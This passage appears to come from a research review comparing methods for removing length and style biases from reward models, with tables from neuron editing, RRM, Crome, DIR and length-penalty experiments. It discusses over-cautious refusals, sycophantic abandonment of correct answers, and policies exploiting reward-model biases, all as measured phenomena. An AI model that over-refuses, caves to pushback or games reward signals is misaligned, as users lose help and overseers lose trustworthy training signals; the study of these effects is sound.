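| RM-Mistral (7B) | 88.6% to 94.3% | 60.7% to 85.4% | 30.9% to 52.9% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 91.9% to 96.1% | 57.3% to 59.7% | 39.2% to 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 98.4% to 98.6% | 86.0% to 86.6% | 36.8% to 43.0% |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 95.7% to 95.9% | 51.8% to 59.2% | 67.9% to 67.0% |

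Six of the eight models became more accurate on both kinds of request, so they did not simply favour refusals more often. The 3B version of GRM, however, lost 7 points in maths and 3 on requests it should answer, even though it made one of the largest gains on the legal tests.

The main results include only hard pairs, which matters because these edits subtract more than the whole direction. For RM-Mistral the strength was 2.5, which turns any reward for the direction into a penalty 1.5 times as large. If the direction includes elaborate style, accuracy should rise on hard pairs and fall on easy ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues also use only hard pairs. Their combined edits raised mean Safety accuracy from 84.7% to 89.8% and maths accuracy from 40.9% to 48.0%.

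### Editing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons rather than directions. They measure five features of each answer: its length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and how much of its wording repeats the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they correlate each neuron's activation with each feature and select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median value, so the neurons selected for length have the same activations whether the answer is long or short.

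The researchers also chose the number of neurons by testing combinations on the 500 examples, settling on 21,500 (1.7% of the total) for the small version of GRM and 1,900 (0.085%) for FsfairX. The table shows the results on the rest of RewardBench and on RM-Bench.

| Test | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, better answer longer | 89.9% to 90.2% | 95.1% to 95.3% |
| RewardBench, better answer shorter | 89.3% to 89.4% | 77.9% to 78.0% |
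| RewardBench, better answer has more paragraphs | 92.8% to 93.7% | 93.2% to 93.7% |
| RewardBench, better answer has fewer paragraphs | 90.7% to 89.6% | 75.6% to 74.9% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 86.7% to 86.2% | 88.4% to 89.0% |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 71.5% to 71.9% | 75.7% to 75.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 45.7% to 47.6% | 49.8% to 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the trade-offs of length penalties and calibration, as they stress, but it removed almost none of the bias in FsfairX. The 17-point difference between pairs whose better answer is longer and pairs whose better answer is shorter did not shrink, and the small changes on RM-Bench suggest more style bias. GRM, with over ten times as many edited neurons, improved slightly on hard pairs and lost half a point on easy ones.

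Measured paragraph bias grew in both models, although it was one of the five targets. The evidence for a real change is weak. The percentages fit groups of 222 and 279 pairs, in which case the edits changed the net result by no more than three pairs in either group. If the change is real, there are at least two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that the edits for different biases may interfere with one another. A neuron's correlation with paragraph breaks also doesn't show how it affects the score, so some of the selected neurons may have been counteracting the preference for many paragraphs. Fixing their values would then strengthen that preference.

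Shinoda and colleagues trained policies on preferences from the original and edited reward models and tested their honesty on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores were 0.3 to 1.0 points higher with the edited reward models in three of the four combinations and 0.3 points lower in the fourth. These differences are too small to show that the edits made the policies more truthful, but they give no sign of harm. The researchers report no separate Safety score for either reward model.

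## Retraining the reward model to ignore irrelevant features

Retraining a reward model can teach it to recognise qualities it used to miss, such as correct reasoning in a plain answer, whereas editing a finished model can only remove or reweight what it has already learned. Beneficial side effects are therefore more likely with retraining, but harder to attribute to the debiasing.

Some methods add training pairs in which irrelevant features don't predict which response is preferred. Others keep the original pairs and penalise the reward model during training for relying on a particular feature.

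### Shuffling answers across prompts

Singhal and colleagues weakened length bias by adding pairs in which one answer belonged to a different question. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea into a general method. Moving an answer to another prompt changes whether it is good, but not its length, formatting or stock phrases.

For each prompt, the method collects the preferred and rejected answers, plus both answers to each of two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs combine an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different one, and the answer to the prompt is labeled as preferred. In the remaining six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, so the label is a tie.

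Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg and another asks for a history of Rome. A two-line answer about eggs is better for the first prompt, and a long, well-formatted history is better for the second. Length and formatting don't predict which answer is better, so the reward model has to compare each answer with its prompt. The developer doesn't need to list the irrelevant features in advance.

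The researchers trained Gemma-2-9b-it on about 700,000 preference pairs, with and without this method. Both versions were pairwise reward models, which read two answers together and output the probability that the first is better. From a random half of the shuffled pairs, they added those on which the ordinary model's prediction was off by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million pairs.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM | Change (points) |
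|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% | +14.0 |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% | +5.4 |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% | −4.0 |

Policies improved more than one might expect from these scores. The researchers used each reward model to choose answers for DPO training. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM, and average answer length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Leaving out the ties barely changed these results, so most of the gain seems to come from the pairs that teach relevance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers across prompts is effective.

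The win rates on AlpacaEval's general instructions don't show whether the loss in Reasoning made the policy worse at maths or code. RewardBench may not show this either. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a reward model's RewardBench score correlates only weakly with the results of policies optimised against it.

### Why accuracy on reasoning fell

Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features affect maths and code less than other subjects. This might explain why the Reasoning score did not improve, but not why it fell by 4 points.

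In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) help to test the explanation by training ordinary and RRM models on UltraFeedback, a general collection of about 60,000 preference pairs that was one of the eight sources in the original mixture. They trained three base models in two forms each, and RRM raised Reasoning accuracy in five of the six cases. For the pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT model, the closest match to the original experiment, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3%. Over three training runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for the ordinary model and 0.2 for RRM, so the original 4-point fall was probably not due to chance.

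Shuffling therefore doesn't always harm reasoning, and the training data may explain the difference. About a fifth of the pairs in the original sources came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. The ordinary model trained on that mixture scored 94.6% on Reasoning, nearly 9 points more than the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, so its score had more room to fall.

The shuffled pairs could have reduced that advantage in two ways. Most of these pairs only require the model to check whether an answer is on topic, and they greatly outnumber the original pairs, some of which require it to check a solution. The labels also suit maths poorly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still an acceptable response to its own prompt, but a rejected maths solution may be wrong and still be labelled the better answer in four of the eight relevance comparisons. Neither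 explanation has been tested directly.

The same rule can mislabel refusals. If the rejected answer to a dangerous request complies with the request, the rule ranks that answer above a refusal borrowed from another prompt. The filter would tend to keep this pair, because a reward model that correctly scores the refusal higher contradicts the label. On harmless requests, the rule correctly ranks helpful answers above borrowed refusals.

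Only about 3% of the original source pairs came from a dedicated safety collection, so mislabelled refusals may have been too rare to prevent the rise in Safety. In the UltraFeedback experiments, however, RRM raised Safety in only four of six cases and lowered it by 2.8 points in the case closest to the original.

### Teaching the model which differences matter

Srivastava and colleagues propose their own method, Crome, which adds quality pairs and neutral pairs to the training data.

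The answers in a quality pair differ in a relevant quality, such as factuality. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, identifies five such qualities and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. An improved version should score higher than the original, and a worsened version should score lower.

The answers in a neutral pair should differ only in ways that don't matter. Crome produces these pairs by moving two answers to an unrelated prompt and labelling them a tie, much as RRM does. The loss for a tie depends on the difference Δ between the two scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability σ(Δ):

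$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right] $$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

An answer might correctly explain that yeast makes bread rise by releasing carbon dioxide. Changing the gas to oxygen creates a quality pair, in which the reward model should prefer the correct version. If the incorrect version is also shorter, the model could learn to favour length instead of accuracy. Using both versions as answers to a question about resetting a router creates a neutral pair, in which the model should prefer neither because both are irrelevant. Training on the neutral pair discourages the model from favouring length.

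The researchers also tried changing irrelevant features directly by paraphrasing answers, but a paraphrase can change an answer's meaning. The version that used unrelated prompts scored highest on RewardBench. After filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size.

| Reward model | Safety, ordinary | Safety, RRM | Safety, Crome | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, RRM | Reasoning, Crome |
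|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 74.0% | 75.3% | 82.2% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 42.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% | 46.7% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
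| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% | 79.3% | 73.4% | 83.5% |

Crome raised Safety by 8 to 15 points over the ordinary models. It raised Reasoning by 4 to 9 points, except for a 39-point gain in the pairwise Gemma-2-2B model, which had started below chance. Chat Hard rose by 7 to 17 points, while Chat fell by up to 1.5. Srivastava and colleagues highlight gains of up to 13.2 points in Safety and 7.2 in Reasoning, but they measured these against RRM, not an ordinary model.

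The method also made the reward model rely less on irrelevant features. The researchers reconstructed reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model's accuracy on the altered examples rose from 60.0% to 72.7%, although its training didn't target these alterations.

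### Better judgment or more refusals?

A reward model can gain accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts just by favouring refusals. Srivastava and colleagues checked for this with WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote N answers to each prompt, and each pairwise reward model selected one. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts for which the selected answer was harmful.

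| N | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, RRM | Attack success, Crome | Harmless prompts refused, ordinary | Harmless prompts refused, RRM | Harmless prompts refused, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

At N = 32, Crome reduced attack success by 2.7 points compared with the ordinary model and increased refusals of harmless prompts by only 0.2 points. A general preference for refusals is therefore unlikely to explain the whole safety gain. But the reduction in attack success is much smaller than the same model's 9.7-point gain in Safety on RewardBench. Choosing from more answers also made the selected ones more harmful with all three reward models, though the increase was slower with Crome.

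Srivastava and colleagues used the same selection method to test reasoning on GSM8K. Crome consistently selected correct solutions more often than the other two models, so its gain in Reasoning extends beyond RewardBench.

These results make Crome the strongest candidate for a beneficial side effect of debiasing. However, the quality pairs teach the reward model about factuality and other real qualities, so better judgment of reasoning may be a direct result of that training. Every version with neutral pairs did better on average than a version with quality pairs alone, which suggests that reducing reliance on irrelevant features also helped. The researchers didn't report a version with only neutral pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gain in Safety or Reasoning came from debiasing.

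Some of the improvement may also come from the language model that writes the pairs, because its rewrites contain knowledge that the reward model lacks. With the open-weight Gemma-3-27B-IT in place of Gemini, training still raised Safety from 76.1% to 83.5% and Reasoning from 84.8% to 91.1%. The gains therefore don't depend on Gemini, but Gemma-3-27B-IT is also larger and newer than the reward model it helped to train. The language model's standards matter too, because the chosen qualities may be only those it considers relevant, as the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges.

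### Removing information about length

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keep the original pairs and change the training objective. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

$$I(\text{predicted preference};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\ \text{bias})$$

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, whereas an ordinary correlation can be zero even when they have a curved relationship. The setting λ controls the strength of the debiasing.

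Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so the researchers approximate it. The first term becomes the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second term, a small classifier receives the difference between the reward model's activations for the two answers and predicts whether the preferred answer is longer. The penalty is the log probability the classifier gives to the correct label, minus the average log probability it gives to the labels of all pairs in the batch.

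If the preferred answer is longer in half of the pairs, the penalty is about 1.1 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and zero when it can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier fail, as in adversarial methods for removing social categories from language classifiers.

The debiasing was mild. On RM-Bench, the pooled correlation between score and length was 0.53 for an ordinary model and 0.47 for DIR. Li and colleagues then used PPO to train two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama-3 model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table compares DIR with an ordinary Skywork reward model.

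| Benchmark | Llama-3.1, before PPO | Llama-3.1, ordinary | Llama-3.1, DIR | Llama-3, before PPO | Llama-3, ordinary | Llama-3, DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| ProcessBench (finding errors in maths) | 25.4% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 64.5% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.1% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 63.4% |
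| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 77.2% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8% | 70.1% | 78.0% | 44.9% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| RACE (reading) | 66.5% | 53.9% | 62.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 32.6% | 49.0% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Average | 62.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 59.3% |

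On the four reasoning benchmarks at the top of the table, DIR beat the ordinary reward model in seven of eight comparisons, though usually by less than 2 points. This is fair evidence that removing some length bias did not harm the policies' reasoning, but only weak evidence that it helped.

The averages are less reliable. TriviaQA accounts for about three quarters of Llama-3.1's 3.4-point gain over its starting score. Llama-3.1's RACE results ranged from 53.9% to 78.9% across the reward models tested. Swings this large after a short training run may reflect changes in how the policy formatted its answers rather than in its knowledge. None of the nine benchmarks tests refusals.

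### Safety and agreement after information-theoretic debiasing

Li and colleagues report reward model results separately for safety and reasoning in an experiment with two biases. They trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, after adding the phrase "Yes, you are right" to some answers. The phrase appeared in 40% or 80% of the examples they selected, and it was in the preferred answer 70% of the time. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench.

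| Reward model | Safety, 40% altered | Maths, 40% altered | Code, 40% altered | Safety, 80% altered | Maths, 80% altered | Code, 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 64.2% | 53.7% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 53.1% |
| DIR, length | 89.1% | 64.6% | 53.1% | 87.2% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| DIR, length and agreement | 88.7% | 65.1% | 55.3% | 88.1% | 64.9% | 54.0% |

Removing information about length raised Safety scores by 4.6 and 6.4 points but barely changed maths or code scores. The Safety gains may only reflect a greater preference for short refusals, and the combined Safety score doesn't show whether accuracy on harmless requests fell.

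Adding the length term also removed much of the resistance to flattery gained from the agreement term. Li and colleagues added the agreeing phrase to rejected answers and measured how often the reward model still chose correctly. With 40% of the training examples altered, accuracy was 82.6% for the ordinary model, 88.6% after debiasing for agreement alone and 84.4% after debiasing for both features. They didn't test a model debiased only for length, so the results don't show whether length debiasing alone makes a reward model more susceptible to agreement. The test also uses one fixed phrase, so it doesn't cover answers that adopt a user's mistaken claim.

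In the main length experiment, strengthening the length penalty by raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered the Safety and maths scores on RM-Bench by only about 0.2 points each. But accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on hard pairs and fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy rose slightly on RM-Bench but dropped sharply on RewardBench, and Li and colleagues described the stronger setting as overcorrection.

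The researchers also tested DIR on formatting, after adding a small number of training pairs that falsely labelled bold or list-formatted answers as better. An ordinary model scored the formatted version of an answer higher about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for DIR. On a filtered version of RewardBench, Safety and Reasoning each rose by at least 6.5 points, while Chat fell by 5.3. Part of the gains in Safety and Reasoning may come from undoing damage caused by the added false labels.

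### Fitting the bias during training

Zhao and colleagues also penalise dependence on length, but they first train a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. This network can fit a curve, so the estimated effect of an extra word can vary with length. Training then alternates between the two models every eight steps. The small network updates its estimate of the length effect, while the reward model learns to fit the annotators' choices without correlating with that estimate.

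| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point in either direction, although the models' preference for longer answers shrank considerably. If both kinds of pair count equally, accuracy rises by 0.9 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Gemma. This supports the researchers' argument that retraining removed a shortcut without harming the models' judgment, though they acknowledge that the right correlation between score and length may not be zero.

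The method measures correlation across answers to different prompts, so it could go wrong in the same way as Huang and colleagues' calibration. DIR avoids this by comparing the lengths of two answers to the same prompt.

After DPO, the policies trained with bias fitting wrote shorter answers and followed instructions slightly better. On IFEval, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 19.0% for Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues give no separate results for safety or reasoning.

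### What separates the gains from the losses

The comparison between RRM and Crome on UltraFeedback is the most informative, because the base models and original data are the same and the training sets are similar in size. Crome was more accurate on both Safety and Reasoning in all six cases. Both methods use ties to discourage reliance on irrelevant features. RRM's other new pairs reward an answer for addressing the right prompt, while Crome's reward it for being better than another answer to the same prompt. Crome's pairs are closer to what a maths benchmark tests, since both solutions in a maths benchmark usually address the problem.

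The source of the pairs probably also matters. RRM only rearranges existing answers, so it adds no information about which solutions are correct, whereas Crome adds rewrites by a more capable model. DIR adds no new pairs, and in the HelpSteer3 experiment its length penalty changed maths and code accuracy by less than 1 point. Removing a bias apparently doesn't have to harm reasoning, but improving reasoning substantially may require new examples of good and bad reasoning.

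Results also depend on which domains the original data cover. RRM's 4-point loss occurred with a mixture rich in reasoning problems, while Crome's gains came with a general collection that left more room for improvement. With pairwise Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 94.4% on Reasoning, almost the same as the 94.6% an ordinary model scored with the richer mixture. The rewritten pairs may therefore provide much of the benefit of a dedicated reasoning collection.

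Training Crome on RRM's original mixture would show whether Crome's quality pairs still help when the data already cover reasoning well. Training RRM on the same mixture without shuffling the maths and code pairs would test whether unsuitable labels caused the fall in its Reasoning score. If the score still fell, the large number of easy relevance pairs would be the more likely cause.

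## Penalising length during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and discourage long answers while training a policy, usually by deducting a fixed number of points per token from each score. The reward model still scores refusals, hedges and worked solutions as before, so any side effect has to appear in what the policy learns to write. In the most detailed test of such side effects, Lamparth and colleagues found that under their strongest penalty the policy answered far fewer factual questions correctly and became slightly more confident.

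### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt (four in this experiment) and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

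Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO estimates the advantage with a critic, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which also appeared in the tests of calibration and erasure. The researchers subtracted a penalty from its scores:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

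They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and no answer could exceed 256 tokens during training. Each run lasted 600 steps. The settings imply one prompt per step, so a run would have used only about 600 prompts.

After training, the policies answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy gave its best guess and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the guesses with the reference answers.

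The researchers used calibration error and AUC to compare the stated probabilities with the results. To calculate calibration error, they sorted the guesses into ten groups by stated confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences. Guesses made with 85% confidence but right only 45% of the time would have an error of 0.40. AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct guesses from wrong ones.

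### What the penalty changed

The table gives averages over the four policies at each setting, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
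| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty left accuracy, confidence and calibration almost unchanged, so the damage at λ = 8 comes from the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues classify this damage as harmful bias substitution because confidence, which they did not target, rose while accuracy fell.

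The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. From λ = 0 to λ = 8, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. The drop in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and the rise in confidence for only 0.04.

The last row of the table reports a test of sycophancy, in which the user objects to the policy's answer and the researchers count how often a correct answer becomes an incorrect one. The rate showed no consistent trend as the penalty increased. It was 58% without a penalty, so a large increase was possible and would have been visible, although Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model already gave in so often that there was little room for one. The test also provides little evidence about other kinds of agreement, such as endorsing a user's bad behaviour, which the same researchers had linked to shorter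 answers.

### Why a length penalty might discourage hedging

The proposed explanation is the incentive described earlier: hedges cost tokens, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

The following invented group of four answers shows how this would work in GRPO. The reward model scores detailed answers 4 points higher than brief ones and deducts 1 point for hedging, which adds 40 tokens.

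| Answer | Tokens | Score | Relative to group average | Score after penalty (λ = 8) | Relative to group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, hedged | 240 | 13 | +1.5 | −6.2 | −4.1 |
| Detailed, direct | 200 | 14 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Brief, hedged | 140 | 9 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Brief, direct | 100 | 10 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +4.1 |

Without the length penalty, a direct answer scores 1 point higher than its hedged counterpart. With the penalty, the gap is 4.2 points, because the hedges' extra tokens lose another 3.2. The penalty also increases the standard deviation of the scores, but even after GRPO divides by it, the pressure against hedging is about three times as strong as before. All of the increase comes from the penalty on the extra tokens. The part due to the reward model's own bias against hedging shrinks by about 30%, because the same 1-point gap is divided by a larger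 standard deviation.

The length penalty could explain why a policy would stop hedging in ordinary answers, but it explains the TriviaQA results less well. Stating a probability of 0.9 takes as much text as stating 0.6, so the penalty gives the policy no direct reason to state a higher number. The policy would have to carry over a habit of sounding certain from ordinary answers to stated probabilities. Dropping hedges also wouldn't explain the fall in accuracy, which is the larger effect, because removing a hedge doesn't make a correct guess wrong.

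Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the trained policies relied more on confidence to earn reward. They argue that this is likely, given what other studies have found about reward models and hedging. They expect that a comparison of equally long answers to the same prompt would show that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that express more confidence. This would confirm that the incentive exists, but not that it caused the loss of accuracy.

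### How strong the evidence is

The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and its results varied greatly between runs. The researchers repeatedly resampled the runs and the questions to calculate an interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. The interval is 0.29 to 0.52, which is far too wide to result from the choice of 1,000 questions. An average of resampled runs can't fall far outside the range of the original runs, so at least one policy must have scored about 0.29 or lower and at least one about 0.52 or higher. The same penalty apparently did severe damage in some runs and very little in others.

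The penalty was also stronger than needed to stop answers from growing. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and at λ = 8 they were 22 tokens shorter. The clearest harm therefore occurred where the developer was rewarding brevity, not just preventing growth in length.

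At λ = 4, accuracy was 0.04 lower than without a penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. Lamparth and colleagues regard this setting as an intermediate stage of the same effect, which four runs were too few to detect reliably. This is plausible, since accuracy, confidence and calibration error all moved in the expected direction. Alternatively, a moderate penalty may be nearly harmless, and the damage may begin only when the penalty starts to dominate the reward.

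Accuracy may also have fallen because the policy refused or failed to give a usable answer more often. This is worth checking because the MMLU results were stable. Forgetting facts should have lowered multiple-choice scores too, but a policy that had learned to write open answers badly might still pick the right letter.

The researchers did not count refusals, but they consider this explanation unlikely. They point out that accuracy and AUC would stay the same if the policy had only shifted its stated probabilities up or down, and that the judge compared guesses with reference answers, not with the reward model's standard of quality. Neither point rules out refusals, because a judge that compares "I don't know" with a reference answer would mark it wrong, and accuracy would fall. The rise in stated confidence is some evidence against the explanation, since a policy that refuses more often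 would probably report more doubt. Counting the refusals and malformed answers would settle the question.

The researchers also accept that the penalty may have affected other features, such as politeness or formatting, but argue that it was harmful regardless, because accuracy fell. This is a fair defence of the claim that the penalty did harm, but it doesn't show that confidence was the cause.

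An independent audit of the same reward model gives other candidates. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, tested 17 properties of answers and found 10 that the reward model rewarded but a stronger language model rated unfavourably. These included invented supporting details and made-up quotations from named officials. The audit did not cover confidence, and a trained policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

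### Over-cautious answers under a length penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a possible side effect on safety in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They used PPO to train policies based on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with and without a length penalty. During training, GPT-4 repeatedly compared each policy's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

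The ordinary policies improved at first and then became much worse. The length penalty made training more stable, but win rates still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to habits that a length penalty doesn't address, such as excessive caution, and illustrate this with sample answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe the behaviour as over-cautious refusals and treat it as another case of pressure moving to an untargeted feature.

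The evidence doesn't support such a specific conclusion. GPT-4's win rates measure general quality, and the researchers did not measure whether policies trained with the penalty were more cautious than those trained without it. Excessive caution may have been just as common without the penalty. Miao and colleagues list it, along with redundancy, among the usual results of over-training on a reward model. On their account, the penalty failed to remove the caution rather than causing it.

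A length penalty could nevertheless encourage refusals, since they are usually short. At λ = 4, a refusal that is 300 tokens shorter than a helpful answer gains a 12-point advantage. The reward model in this experiment may have added to the effect. Its training data, from Anthropic, included comparisons for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model trained for harmlessness tended to score shorter answers higher.

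Miao and colleagues also compared several policies with one trained by their own method, EPPO, which penalises changes in the policy's final layer instead of penalising length. These results allow an indirect comparison between the other policies. The table shows how often EPPO won, so a lower figure means the other policy did better. Most of the harmlessness prompts are attempts to elicit harmful content.

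| Base model | Helpfulness prompts, no penalty | Helpfulness prompts, length penalty | Harmlessness prompts, no penalty | Harmlessness prompts, length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76% | 69% | 78% | 52% |
| Llama2-7B | 65% | 54% | 72% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 45% | 62% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 72% | 66% | 78% | 54% |

The length penalty helped on both kinds of prompt and with all four models, but it helped much more on the harmlessness prompts. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The penalty may have made the policies more likely to refuse, which is often the right response to these prompts, or it may have prevented rambling answers to difficult requests. Telling these explanations apart would require counting refusals of harmless requests that merely sound alarming.

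### An earlier case with relevance instead of length

A similar trade-off appeared three years before the GRPO experiment, in work that was not about debiasing. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a policy to answer questions using passages of text. Three reward models scored its answers for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and PPO maximised a weighted sum of their scores. The researchers varied only the weight on relevance.

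| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factually correct | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |

Doubling the weight on relevance made answers about a third shorter and lowered both of the other scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model discouraged background information, so the policy answered questions directly and drew less on the passages. Without that support, it made more factual errors. Of the 30 examples they read, 24 fitted this pattern.

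As in the GRPO result, factual accuracy fell after training with a reward that favoured brevity. But relevance is a real quality, not a spurious feature, and the policy was still rewarded for accuracy and completeness. The same reward models also both trained the policy and produced the scores in the table. Lamparth and colleagues mention both limitations and conclude that the result could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

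Part of the fall in factual accuracy may come from how the researchers measured it. An answer with one false sentence and four sentences copied from the passages is 80% correct. Removing one copied sentence lowers this to 75% without adding any errors. The policies with a low weight on relevance did quote more from the passages, which would raise their scores.

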